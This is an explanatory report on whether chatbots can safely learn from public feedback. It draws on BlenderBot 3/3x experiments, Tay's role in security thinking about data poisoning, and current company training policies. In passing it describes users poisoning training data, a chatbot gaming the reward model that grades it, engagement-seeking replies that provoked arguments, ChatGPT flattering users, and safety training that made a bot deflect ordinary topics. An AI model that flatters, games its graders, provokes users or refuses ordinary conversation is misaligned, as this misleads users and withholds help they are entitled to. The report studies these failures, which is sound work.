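*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyzes a system that learns online, under simplified mathematical assumptions. Attackers can reverse the answers to at most C of K comparisons. The paper proves a limit on the system's total loss compared with the best possible choices. This limit combines the ordinary loss from learning, which grows with the square root of K, and a penalty for corrupted feedback, which grows in proportion to C.

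If C is fixed, the penalty per comparison shrinks toward zero as the system keeps learning. But if trolls always supply 5% of the feedback, C grows in proportion to K, and the proof no longer guarantees that the penalty per comparison will shrink toward zero. A public chatbot is more likely to face the second case, because new trolls can arrive for as long as it stays open.

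## Did the public's conversations make BlenderBot better?

The public's conversations did make BlenderBot better, but only after Meta had selected carefully from them. A small version of BlenderBot 3 gave worse replies when Meta's researchers trained it on everything users had typed, but better ones when they trained it on the bot's own replies, sorted into good and bad. BlenderBot 3x, a large model trained in much the same way, then beat the original in a test with human judges. Much of the improvement was due to paid crowdworkers, though, and the training alone did not make the bot safer with hostile users.

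### What the public supplied

The 353,000 conversations that Meta released contain 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They run from August 2022 to January 2023, according to *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), which later used the same data. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues used the conversations up to 17 November.

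Only 31% of users rated anything, and they rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. To find out why, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) had 40 people talk to the bot for 10 to 20 minutes and then interviewed them (*The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*). One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and would not evaluate the chat until afterwards. People may therefore be least likely to rate the conversations they enjoy most. However, the study's experiment gives this idea little support. Half the participants saw a simple cartoon face beside the chat. They found the bot more engaging than the others did (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5) and said they were more willing to give feedback (4.1 against 3.6), although the second difference could easily be chance.

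To check the ratings, Xu and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each message in a sample and took the majority view.

| What users said about the bot's message | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No feedback | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% |

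Crowdworkers disagreed with about half of all thumbs-downs, after adjusting for how often users gave each reason. The users may still have been right, since they knew best what they wanted to talk about. Their thumbs-downs were still informative, as crowdworkers judged about 51% of disliked messages bad, compared with 17.5% of unrated messages. Thumbs-ups were less informative because most of the bot's messages were good anyway.

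### How hostile were the users?

Xu and colleagues called a conversation "adversarial" if the website's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this rule, about 60,000 of 228,000 conversations were adversarial, or 26%, which they rounded to 30%.

The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. One flagged message is enough to classify a 19-message conversation as adversarial, but a 40-message conversation needs three. With a cut-off of 2%, the share would be 42%, and with 1% it would be 47%. The paper also describes the result as a share of participants, although the rule sorts conversations and one person can hold several. Saying that 30% of users were trolls would therefore be a poor summary.

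The two groups behaved differently whichever cut-off is used. Crowdworkers judged 75.4% of users' messages good in standard conversations and 45.5% in adversarial ones. With the 1% cut-off, the figures were 80.7% and 55.2%. The crowdworkers found 4.8% of users' messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 23.0% in adversarial ones.

The bot scored better than its users in both groups, with 85.5% and 77.2% of its messages judged good. This isn't very surprising, because one of the most common faults in users' messages was ignoring what the bot had just said, which is reasonable for someone trying out a chatbot. But a model that imitated those users would learn to ignore people too.

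Hostile users may still have rated the bot's replies honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged 80.9% of liked messages to be good, compared with 76.6% of unrated ones. If these users had systematically liked the worst replies, the liked messages would have scored lower.

Publicity may have brought in much of the hostility. Before the official launch, Meta ran a small trial with advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that its users were much less adversarial, set off the safety classifier less often, and talked much less about divisive politics and Meta itself. After the news stories and social media posts, many people came to talk about those subjects. People had also joined in with Tay after seeing what others had got it to post.

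The paper gives no figures for the trial launch, and an earlier sample fits this account less well. Crowdworkers found about 13% of messages rude or inappropriate in the early sample that Ju and colleagues studied in August 2022, compared with 10% in the later data. The date suggests that the early messages came from the trial launch, though the paper does not state this. If they did, there was plenty of abuse before the press coverage. However, the early users were talking to a smaller version of the bot, and the samples may differ in other ways.

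Xu and colleagues also suggest that a friendly face can encourage friendly conversations. The experiment by Behrooz and colleagues doesn't establish this, because it measured what people thought of the bot, not how politely they wrote to it.

### Public ratings against paid judgments

Meta could not pay people to judge millions of replies, so Xu and colleagues trained reward models to do it. They compared several sources of training data by how often the resulting model agreed with crowdworkers about whether a message was good:

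| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public ratings | 80.7% |
| Public ratings, after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
| Paid annotations | 88.8% |
| Paid annotations and filtered public ratings | 89.2% |

Removing unreliable users with one of the user-level filters from Meta's research on trolls gained only 1.3 percentage points, perhaps because most of the ratings were already sincere.

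Paid annotations were far more useful per item. In a separate comparison, a reward model trained on 1,931 of them reached 82.5% accuracy, while one trained on about 80,000 public ratings reached 80.7%. Adding the public ratings to those 1,931 annotations raised accuracy to 83.8%, but adding them to all 19,312 paid annotations made almost no difference.

This comparison favors the paid annotations, because crowdworkers also supplied the test answers. A reward model trained on their judgments would learn their standards, including any that the public didn't share. The test also left out messages that the three crowdworkers disagreed on, so accuracy on ordinary messages was probably lower.

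More recent work has got much better results from public data. *WildReward* trained reward models on 186,000 examples from people's conversations with ChatGPT, without paying anyone to compare replies. A language model estimated how satisfied each user was from what they wrote next. The reward models did about as well as conventional ones on several standard tests, and better on a test designed to catch a preference for style over accuracy. They also improved when the same amount of data came from more people. This suggests that the public can give useful feedback, and that Meta's public ratings were weak partly because a click contains so little information.

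### How the Cringe loss uses bad replies

Ordinary language model training needs good examples, because it makes the model more likely to write whatever it is shown. To use the bad replies as well, Meta turned to a method that Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, had recently developed. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. For each bad reply, the Cringe loss works through the text one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time):

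1. Give the model the conversation and the part of the bad reply that comes before the word.
2. Get the model's score for every possible next word. A higher score makes a word more likely.
3. Set aside the word from the bad reply, take a few of the highest-scoring words that remain, and pick one at random, favoring those with higher scores.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the score of the bad reply's word and raise the score of the alternative.

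If *b* is the score of the word from the bad reply and *a* is the score of the alternative, the loss for that word is:

loss = log(1 + e^(b − a))

If the bad reply's word scores 5 and the alternative scores 4, the loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. If training changes the scores to 3 and 5, the loss falls to about 0.13. Pushing the scores further apart would then reduce the loss only slightly, so training makes little further change to them.

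An older method, unlikelihood training, only lowers the probability of an unwanted word. Other words must then become more likely, and some of them may be just as bad. The Cringe loss also raises the probability of a specific word, chosen from those the model already gave a fairly high probability. That word can still be a poor choice, since it comes from the same model that wrote the bad reply. The Cringe loss also penalizes every word in a bad reply, including harmless ones, because a thumbs down doesn't identify which words were bad. Training on good replies at the same time should limit the damage.

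The researchers can then repeat the process. The improved model writes new replies to the same conversations, a reward model labels them good or bad, and the researchers continue training with these replies added. Repeating the process is useful because the new model makes different mistakes from the old one. In tests on avoiding toxic replies, contradictions and unhelpful answers, Adolphs and colleagues found that two rounds did better than every competing method they tried, including Director, which Meta had promoted when it launched BlenderBot 3.

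### Raw data against selected data

Xu and colleagues tested different ways of using the conversations on a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights, because training the full model repeatedly would have cost too much. Their main automatic score was the share of a model's replies that a reward model labeled good. That reward model was trained on paid annotations, public ratings and existing safety data. They also measured how many words the replies shared with replies written by members of the laboratory. This overlap is low for every model because two good replies can use quite different words.

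| Data added to the small model's training | Automatic score | Overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Other published dialogue data | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All of the users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All of the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Bot's messages with users' own ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Bot's messages, labeled by a reward model trained only on public ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
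| Bot's messages that the main reward model labeled good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Bot's messages that the main reward model labeled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

(All the models below the second row also trained on the other published dialogue data. The paper's text gives 90.4% for the second round, apparently by mistake.)

Training BlenderBot to imitate its users made it worse. Players' lines had been good training data in LIGHT, Meta's fantasy game, but BlenderBot's users often tested the bot, insulted it or changed the subject.

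Training on all of the bot's own messages changed little, because it reinforced the bad ones along with the good. Most of the improvement came from keeping only the replies that the reward model labeled good, which raised the automatic score from 84.2% to 90.3%. Adding the bad replies, with the Cringe loss, raised that score by only 0.1 points more, but it more clearly improved overlap with the experts' replies.

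Users' ratings also worked better when the researchers used them to train a reward model than when they trained the chatbot directly on the rated messages (89.5% against 85.1%). Users had left most messages unrated. A reward model could label those messages and reduce the effect of some careless ratings.

The automatic score probably exaggerates the improvement. In the last three rows, the same reward model selected the training data and graded the result, so a chatbot can raise its score by learning to write whatever that model labels good, even by mistake. This is less of a problem for the row that used only public ratings, because a different reward model chose its data, although the two models shared some training data. The overlap with experts' replies is an even more independent measure, and it also rose, but only from 16.5 to 17.8.

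Automatic judges can also miss real improvements. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, put errors into good answers and had language models revise them, with and without feedback pointing to the error. In 205 cases, a strong model fixed the error only when it had the feedback. A second model, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of these cases. The judge did better on revisions by a weaker model, preferring the corrected answer 80.9% of the time. Automatic scores are therefore useful for choosing between training methods, but weak evidence of how much users' feedback helped.

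The public seems to have helped BlenderBot 3x mainly by giving it messages to answer that were unlike anything in Meta's earlier data. Adding good and bad examples from other published conversations had not helped at all. But training on users' own writing made the bot worse, and most of the accuracy in judging its replies came from paid crowdworkers.

Other studies of training on user data have had mixed results. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, some of the same Meta team again found that filtering turned a small gain into a large one. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on users' feedback improved a model's results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Users may have less to teach a model about difficult problems, where they often can't tell whether an answer is right.

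### The large model

The researchers then trained a full-size model from the same starting point as the original BlenderBot 3, using three rounds of the Cringe loss. They also discarded good examples from any user whose conversations included unsafe messages.

Crowdworkers judged the models' replies in 213 demo conversations that the researchers had kept out of the reward model's training. They rated 85.3% of the original model's replies as good, compared with 88.7% of the new model's after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. Over the three rounds, nonsensical replies fell from 4.6% to 2.5%, and replies that ignored the user's last message fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

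A difference of nine percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a sample this small, and human judgments are much better evidence than the automatic score. But the sample included only conversations with safe contexts, so it doesn't show how the new model handled hostile users. Some of the later improvement may also have come from other changes the researchers made after the first round. They noticed that the reward model was missing some bad replies, so they added handwritten rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They also began to discard examples when the reward model's confidence was below 80%.

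Meta also put the new model on its public website. Across 957 conversations with the two models, users liked 3.47% of the new model's messages and 2.12% of the original's. They disliked 1.40% of the new model's messages and 1.63% of the original's.

These percentages come from very few ratings. The bot sent about 12 messages per conversation in the earlier data. If the new conversations were similar and Meta split them evenly, each model sent about 5,800 messages. The new model would have received roughly 200 likes and the original about 120, which is probably a real difference unless a few users supplied most of them. The dislikes would be about 80 and 95, a difference that could easily be chance. Users called 0.07% of the new model's messages inappropriate, compared with 0.15% of the original's, but that would be about four messages instead of nine. They also called slightly more of the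 new model's messages nonsensical, which contradicts the crowdworkers.

### Why better replies were not safer replies

Training on the reward model's labels did not make the small model safer, even though the reward model's own training had included safety data. The researchers tested the small model on four groups of conversations, from friendly to very hostile, and used an updated safety classifier to check its replies. In the most hostile group, the classifier marked 64.2% of replies safe before the reward-based training and 59.8% after it. The percentages are consistent with a test of 500 replies per group, and if that was its size, the drop could be due to chance.

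Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Safety was only one of many things that made a reply good, and some of the replies labeled good may have been unsafe. Training on users' complaints can also make a reward model less safe. *WildReward* found 572 cases, only 0.3% of the data, in which a user had objected to a chatbot's justified refusal, and corrected their labels. Without the correction, the smaller of its two reward models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with it.

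Meta's researchers tried several ways to teach safety directly:

| Safety training added to the small model | Automatic quality score | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| One fixed safe reply | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies, plus examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 99.6% |
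| All of these except the fixed reply | 88.8% | 99.8% |

Penalizing unsafe replies barely helped and often made the model incoherent. It discouraged certain replies without providing enough examples of what to write instead.

Next, the researchers paired hostile conversations with a prepared answer: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" This made the model very safe but almost useless, because it gave the same answer in ordinary conversations. Varying the answer's wording and naming the subject in it helped the model connect it to particular topics. The researchers then used the Cringe loss to penalize the model for changing the subject in safe conversations. The resulting model kept its quality score of 90.4% and gave safe replies 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations.

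These safety figures have the same weakness as the quality scores, because the classifier that marked the replies had also picked out the unsafe examples for training. It was much better than the original classifier at recognizing unsafe messages from the demo, scoring 98 out of 100 instead of 51. The original's score was bound to be low, since it had already classified as safe any unsafe reply that reached a user. But on the disguised abuse that Dinan and colleagues had collected, the new classifier's score fell from 86 to 79, so it might have counted a reply as safe if it insulted someone without using offensive words. The paper describes performance on the older datasets as unaffected, which is true only of the other three.

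It is also unclear how far these results apply to BlenderBot 3x. The paper reports safety experiments only for the small model, and its account of the large model's training doesn't mention the prepared safe replies. Meta's statement that BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses in challenging situations is plausible, but no crowdworkers tested the large model in hostile conversations.

### Training a bot to keep people talking

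A company could learn from how users respond instead of asking them for ratings. Pang and colleagues tried this with the BlenderBot 3 data. They trained classifiers to predict, for example, whether the user would reply at all, write at least 20 words, or respond with joy. The small version of the bot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier picked the one with the highest score.

Crowdworkers preferred replies chosen to get long answers over the original bot's replies, with a win rate 12 percentage points higher than the loss rate. But the share of unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5%. Choosing replies just to keep the user talking was worse. Crowdworkers liked those replies no better than the original bot's, and the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%. The researchers suspect that these replies provoked people into answering.

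Choosing replies that were likely to bring joy worked better. These replies also beat the original, by 9.5 points, while controversial replies fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%. All of these classifiers learned from the same conversations, including the hostile ones. What the bot learned depended on which responses the researchers counted as success, and counting a reply as good because someone answered it rewarded the bot for starting arguments.

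## Did Tay and BlenderBot 3 make companies cautious about learning from users?

Tay made some people more careful, mainly at Microsoft and among computer security specialists. But it is probably not the main reason companies avoid updating chatbots continuously. They have other good reasons to keep a model fixed while people use it, some of which predate Tay. BlenderBot 3 can't have started the caution, because Meta was already cautious when it opened the demo.

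### What the cautious rule allows

The rule allows a company to train on what people type, but the company must first collect the messages and select which to use, then test the retrained model before releasing it. After release, the model's weights stay fixed until the next version.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre put much of this into official guidance in August 2022. In *Principles for the security of machine learning*, it told developers to validate updates "as if they are new models or datasets". They should filter incoming data, for example with a detector for hateful words, and set targets that a retrained model must meet before use. They should also have people test some updates by hand and keep records that let them return to an earlier version.

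The NCSC sets no minimum delay, so the delay lasts only as long as the security checks take. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the agency expected that some systems might produce new versions several times a day, and wanted developers to reassess security each time.

The NCSC calls learning after release a "double-edged sword" because, despite its risks, it can correct errors, keep a system up to date and give attackers a moving target. The agency defines continual learning as any case in which data collected during operation affects the model's behavior. Cleverbot's reply bank would count, even though saving a new line doesn't change any weights. The agency accepts lighter testing for an update that affects only one local copy of a model, because a mistake there can do less damage.

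### What Microsoft changed after Tay

Six months after Tay, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Quartz that one of his biggest lessons was the need for AI that can resist a "corpus attack", in which people pollute the text a system learns from. He compared this to the way ordinary software has to withstand a flood of malicious traffic. He also asked whether a company should first launch a bot on a different body of text "and watch".

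This is the most direct evidence that Tay made Microsoft's management think about what its bots learned from, although Nadella did not state outright that anyone had polluted Tay's data. He had not turned against letting bots learn after release. In the same interview, he described a customer-service bot that passes difficult questions to a human agent and learns from how the agent handles them, so it learns from employees rather than anonymous strangers.

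*Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI. By his account, the lesson was to take safety and ethics seriously, not to avoid releasing such a bot again. He was speaking the week Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, when it suited the company to present an old failure as useful preparation. But ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* similarly describes Tay as a wake-up call for a company that had few internal processes for governing AI. Both accounts discuss responsible AI in general, and neither mentions a rule on training with users' conversations.

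Zo, the chatbot Microsoft released in December 2016, better shows what the company did differently. Microsoft first offered it on the messaging app Kik, where an offensive reply would attract less attention than on Twitter. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Zo declined to discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter, and suggested talking about who invented the pickle. VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot refuses to talk politics, unlike its scandal-prone cousin Tay* adds that Zo had no opinion on the existence of God.

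These precautions limited what Zo would talk about and who would see it, but Microsoft could have taken all of them and still trained the bot on every conversation. They were also incomplete. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which someone told Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo replied, "Heck women:(".

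Microsoft (2018) then published guidelines for companies that build bots. Lili Cheng, the executive who announced them, credited lessons from Zo and from Cortana, the company's voice assistant, but did not mention Tay. The news site VentureBeat linked the guidelines to Tay in *Microsoft's conversational AI has come a long way since Tay*. Cheng advised that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid race, gender, religion and politics, and recommended Microsoft's own tool for detecting offensive text. Her announcement contains no rule about learning from users.

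A Microsoft training page on one of the guidelines, *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, recommends filtering both the user's messages and the bot's replies. It also warns that open-ended conversation is high-risk because it needs a lot of prepared content and monitoring. That advice fits what went wrong with Tay. But the page also recommends letting a bot learn from users' reports of misuse, apparently once someone has confirmed them.

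Microsoft's chatbots also kept learning from users in China, where XiaoIce still took most of its replies from its own past conversations two years after Tay. Tay may have made Microsoft more careful about what its bots learned from.

### How Tay became the standard warning about poisoning

Tay's influence is easier to see in computer security. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations. They went through a list of attacks on machine learning systems and asked which would hurt each organization most.

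| Most damaging attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private data from the model | 4 |
| Hiding a backdoor in the model | 4 |
| Finding out whether someone's data was used in training | 3 |
| Altering an input to cause a wrong answer | 2 |

These choices add up to 29, but there were only 28 organizations and each could pick only one attack. At least one number must be wrong, though poisoning would still come first even if its correct count were nine.

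The researchers suggest that poisoning had caught companies' attention "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". Their direct evidence comes from one medium-sized financial technology company, which used machine learning to suggest financial products and worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". The other nine choices may have had nothing to do with Tay, since an organization that never trains on conversations can still fear poisoning if it buys data or collects it from the web.

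All eight authors worked at Microsoft, and people may be more likely to think of Tay when Microsoft employees are questioning them. The sample also left out startups, and 22 of the 28 organizations were in fields where security matters more than usual, such as banking and health care. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute nevertheless changed the researchers' "perhaps" to "probably".

Organizations worried about poisoning, but few did much about it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, only three said they secured their machine learning systems. One security analyst found such attacks "futuristic" compared with fake emails and ordinary malware. Only six of the 28 organizations were ready to assign staff to the problem. So the interviews are fair evidence that Tay helped make poisoning a familiar idea, but they don't show that any company changed how it trained its models.

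Siva Kumar and colleagues also called for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, like the one security analysts already used for ordinary software. Microsoft and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, released one called the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* in October 2020, with help from companies including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch, as Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Its first few case studies included "Tay Poisoning", the only one of them with poisoning in its title. The catalogue became MITRE ATLAS in 2021.

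The July 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue still includes Tay, along with MITRE's unproven assumption that the bot learned from what people dictated to it. The entry can influence companies because MITRE recommends using the catalogue to plan tests of AI systems. An analyst who looks up poisoning there will find Tay listed as a real incident, alongside attacks that researchers carried out only as exercises.

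Tay appears in many security documents, but they are not independent. Siva Kumar, who led the interviews, also contributed to the threat matrix. The NCSC's 2022 guidance cites Tay twice as a system that malicious users had influenced, and links to Microsoft's apology, which doesn't mention corrupted training data. The agency's later version links to MITRE's entry instead. Two surveys of poisoning, by Cinà and colleagues and by Vassilev and colleagues, also use Tay as an example. These citations show that the story spread widely among people who give security advice, but they are much weaker evidence of how many companies dropped plans to train on raw conversations.

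Researchers who build chatbots have often instead treated Tay as a warning about what a bot might write, whether or not it learned to write it from users. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, several of them at Facebook, use the term "Instigator (Tay) effect" for cases where a bot produces harmful content itself. They distinguish this from agreeing with a user's harmful remark, as Zo did, and from giving dangerous advice in an emergency. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) uses the same classification and calls Tay one of the best-known examples. The natural response to this risk is to test and filter the bot's replies, which a company can do without changing how it collects training data.

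Concern about poisoning seems to have lasted, although the recent evidence is thin. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They asked the eight with neural network experience which kind of attack best described the threat, and five chose submitting large amounts of malicious training data. Two participants wanted developers to filter training data before use, especially for chatbots and other generative AI.

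Twelve people are too few to represent an industry, and the researchers recruited some of them at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. In their background section, Kakkad and colleagues describe Tay as a bot that retrained itself on harmful tweets, again treating a disputed explanation as fact. They have also built the idea into a teaching exercise, in which students feed a bakery's chatbot bad data until it misidentifies a cookie. Students will learn from it that live retraining is risky, even if Tay never worked that way.

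### Did BlenderBot 3 change anyone's mind?

BlenderBot 3 probably wasn't the origin of the cautious rule, because Meta already followed most of it and had been retraining chatbots in batches since at least 2019. Tay may have influenced this design, since the technical paper on BlenderBot 3 cites Tay, but Meta's earlier batch experiments used crowdworkers and players of a fantasy game, who posed much less of a threat.

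BlenderBot 3's weights were not changing during its embarrassing first weekend, so its bad replies were not evidence against learning from users either. Companies should have responded by testing their models better before release, or by checking replies for false claims as well as insults. A company that only stopped collecting feedback would have had the same bad replies and less information about how to fix them.

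Meta does not seem to have become more cautious, since its researchers then trained BlenderBot 3x and later models on real users' conversations. Some researchers may have started selecting data more carefully because Meta found that training on everything users typed made the small model worse. Their reason would be quality as much as safety, since many of the bad messages were merely off topic.

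BlenderBot 3 also had little time to influence other companies before OpenAI released the much more popular ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than four months after Meta opened its demo. Meta did not present BlenderBot 3x until the following June. Any company that changed its policy on user data after November 2022 also had to consider ChatGPT's success and the legal and commercial questions it raised, so such a change would be weak evidence of BlenderBot 3's influence unless the company named BlenderBot 3 as a reason.

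The NCSC published its guidance in the same month that Meta opened the BlenderBot 3 demo, so the agency had almost no chance to take the chatbot into account. We therefore can't judge BlenderBot 3's influence from its absence in that document.

### Other reasons to keep a model fixed

Developers can test a fixed model before release and know that the public is using the same one. If a model keeps learning from users, its weights may change between a user reporting a dangerous reply at noon and the developer investigating that evening. The developer may then be unable to reproduce the fault or tell whether it has gone away. The developer could save a copy of the model every hour, but would still have to work out which copy was the last good one, and restoring it would erase anything useful the model had learned since.

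Software companies had learned to test products before release long before Tay. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, a computer worm called Code Red exploited a single faulty line of code in a Microsoft product in 2001. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security problems. This led to a formal process for finding flaws before release, and the researchers report that 122 organizations, including Google and Facebook, had adopted some form of it by 2020. A company with such a process would have reason to distrust a model that keeps changing after it passes its tests, even if nobody had ever attacked a chatbot.

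Training a model on new material can damage abilities it already had, because the same weights serve many purposes. The NCSC warns about this "forgetting" as well as about malicious users. It can happen without hostile input. After Meta's safety training, for example, the small BlenderBot gave its one fixed, safe reply in ordinary conversations too. The researchers were working on a test version, so they could discard the result. With live updates, the public would have been using the damaged model before anyone measured the problem.

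In its revised guidance, *Machine learning principles*, the NCSC keeps the warning about forgetting and still tells developers to treat a retrained model as a new one. The section on continual learning now mentions Tay only in a link to MITRE's case study, so the agency evidently thinks the advice is sound without the story.

Running one model for everyone costs much less than keeping a separate version for each person. The largest BlenderBot 3 has 175 billion weights, so one copy takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common size. Separate copies for a thousand users would take up 350 terabytes. Training also needs far more memory than answering questions. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 2.8 terabytes for a model of this size. The company would then have to send the new weights to every computer running the model.

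Cost explains why companies rarely give each user a full model that learns only from that user. It is a weaker explanation for why they don't update a shared model live, because valuable enough updates might justify the extra training cost. But cost also makes hostile users a bigger problem, because when a company has to share one model to save money, one person's bad data could affect everybody.

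Privacy law may prevent a company from reusing conversations at all. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the startup Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, in a case about its chatbot Iruda. Scatter Lab had built the bot from private messages that about 600,000 people had submitted to its other apps, which analyzed their relationships. The commission found that mentioning "new services" in a privacy policy was not enough to get those people's consent.

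Iruda had also become notorious for offensive remarks, and Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues list it (under the name Luda) alongside Tay as a bot that users could provoke. But cleaner data and better testing would not have solved the consent problem. Privacy law therefore better explains why a company might ask permission or leave out some conversations than why it would train in batches. Batches do make compliance easier, because they give the company time before training to remove personal details and drop the messages of anyone who withdraws consent.

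### What would separate these reasons from Tay?

The explanations overlap but predict different behavior in some situations. The most useful comparison is with a system used only by trusted people, such as a company's own staff.

| Main reason for fixed weights | What a company would do if it trusted every user | What would make live updates more common |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of another Tay | Update the model live | Filters that reliably catch hostile users |
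| Testing and repair | Keep using fixed versions | Fast, thorough automatic tests |
| Losing old skills | Keep using fixed versions | Training methods that preserve old skills |
| Cost | Update live only if the benefit justified the expense | Cheaper training and storage |
| Privacy law | Update live if users had consented | Clearer consent or looser rules |

Facebook's 2019 self-feeding chatbot comes close to this test, because the researchers trusted their crowdworkers but still retrained the bot in batches. That suggests practical obstacles mattered even without trolls, although the researchers may have used batches simply to make experiments easier to compare.

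By contrast, some systems keep learning despite having many hostile users, so such users are only one factor in a company's decision. Spammers have a strong incentive to corrupt spam filters, and attackers have tried to corrupt Gmail's. But a filter that stops learning soon misses new kinds of spam, so the benefit of quick updates can outweigh the risk. A chatbot gains less from hourly updates, especially if it can look up current news, and its mistakes are more embarrassing.

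The dates when companies changed their practices would also help separate these explanations. If Tay was the main reason, companies that had been updating chatbots live should have stopped soon after March 2016, but not changed how they updated similar systems without public users. If testing was the main concern, companies should have preferred fixed versions both before and after Tay, especially for products where errors have serious consequences. Public accounts of a few famous bots are too sparse to show either pattern.

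The best evidence would be internal records, such as a launch review in which a company dropped a plan for live learning, citing Tay. Even Microsoft has not published such a record, and it is unclear whether the company regularly trained chatbots on live users in the first place.

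## How do companies train on user conversations now?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all train models on conversations with the public, in most cases unless the user opts out. They appear to do it in batches, as Meta did with BlenderBot, and none of them clearly states that its chatbot's weights change while people are talking to it. The fastest cycle any company has described in detail is at Cursor, which makes software for programmers and has released new weights every few hours. Slower updates can also go wrong, as in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, partly because the company had trained it on their ratings.

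### What the policies allow

ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The setting that allows this training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, as OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains.

Anthropic began training on consumer chats later, announcing the change in August 2025 and giving existing users until 8 October to choose whether to take part (Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*). The company presents this as a free choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms permit training unless the user disables it. Anthropic's description is also fair, since users had to answer the question.

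| Company | Are consumer chats used by default? | How users can keep chats out | Preparation the company describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use a temporary chat | Reduces personal information |
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user declines | Turn off the training setting or use an incognito chat | Separates chats from user IDs; filters or obscures sensitive data |
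| Google | Yes, for signed-in adults | Turn off "Keep activity" or use a temporary chat | Has people review some chats, after separating them from accounts |
| Meta | Yes | Delete the chat; some regions have an opt-out | Removes some identifying details, duplicates and low-quality content |
| xAI | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model" or use a private chat | Describes quality filters for its web data, but not for chats |

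The entries for Google come from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, and those for xAI come from its consumer FAQ (xAI, 2025). Meta describes in general terms how it prepares training data. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out, but this may have changed since. Microsoft also trains on conversations with Copilot unless users opt out.

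Rating a reply can override these choices. If someone who has opted out gives ChatGPT a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. That gives it more to learn from than the rating alone, since Meta found with BlenderBot that one click contains little information. xAI may also train on feedback from people who have opted out, and Google may use the last 24 hours of a person's Gemini chats along with their feedback.

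These policies deal much more with protecting privacy than with excluding trolls. Removing a name from an abusive message doesn't remove the abuse. The companies may well filter for hostile users too, but they don't describe anything as specific as Meta's published methods for scoring each user's reliability. Google's human reviewers probably help, since they mark replies as inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Their feedback resembles the paid judgments that improved Meta's reward models the most.

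OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI train on the public's conversations but exclude those of business customers by default. The exclusion makes more sense as a response to customers who want to keep their information confidential than as a defense against trolls. A bank's employees are less likely to sabotage a chatbot than anonymous members of the public, the group that gave Microsoft and Meta so much trouble.

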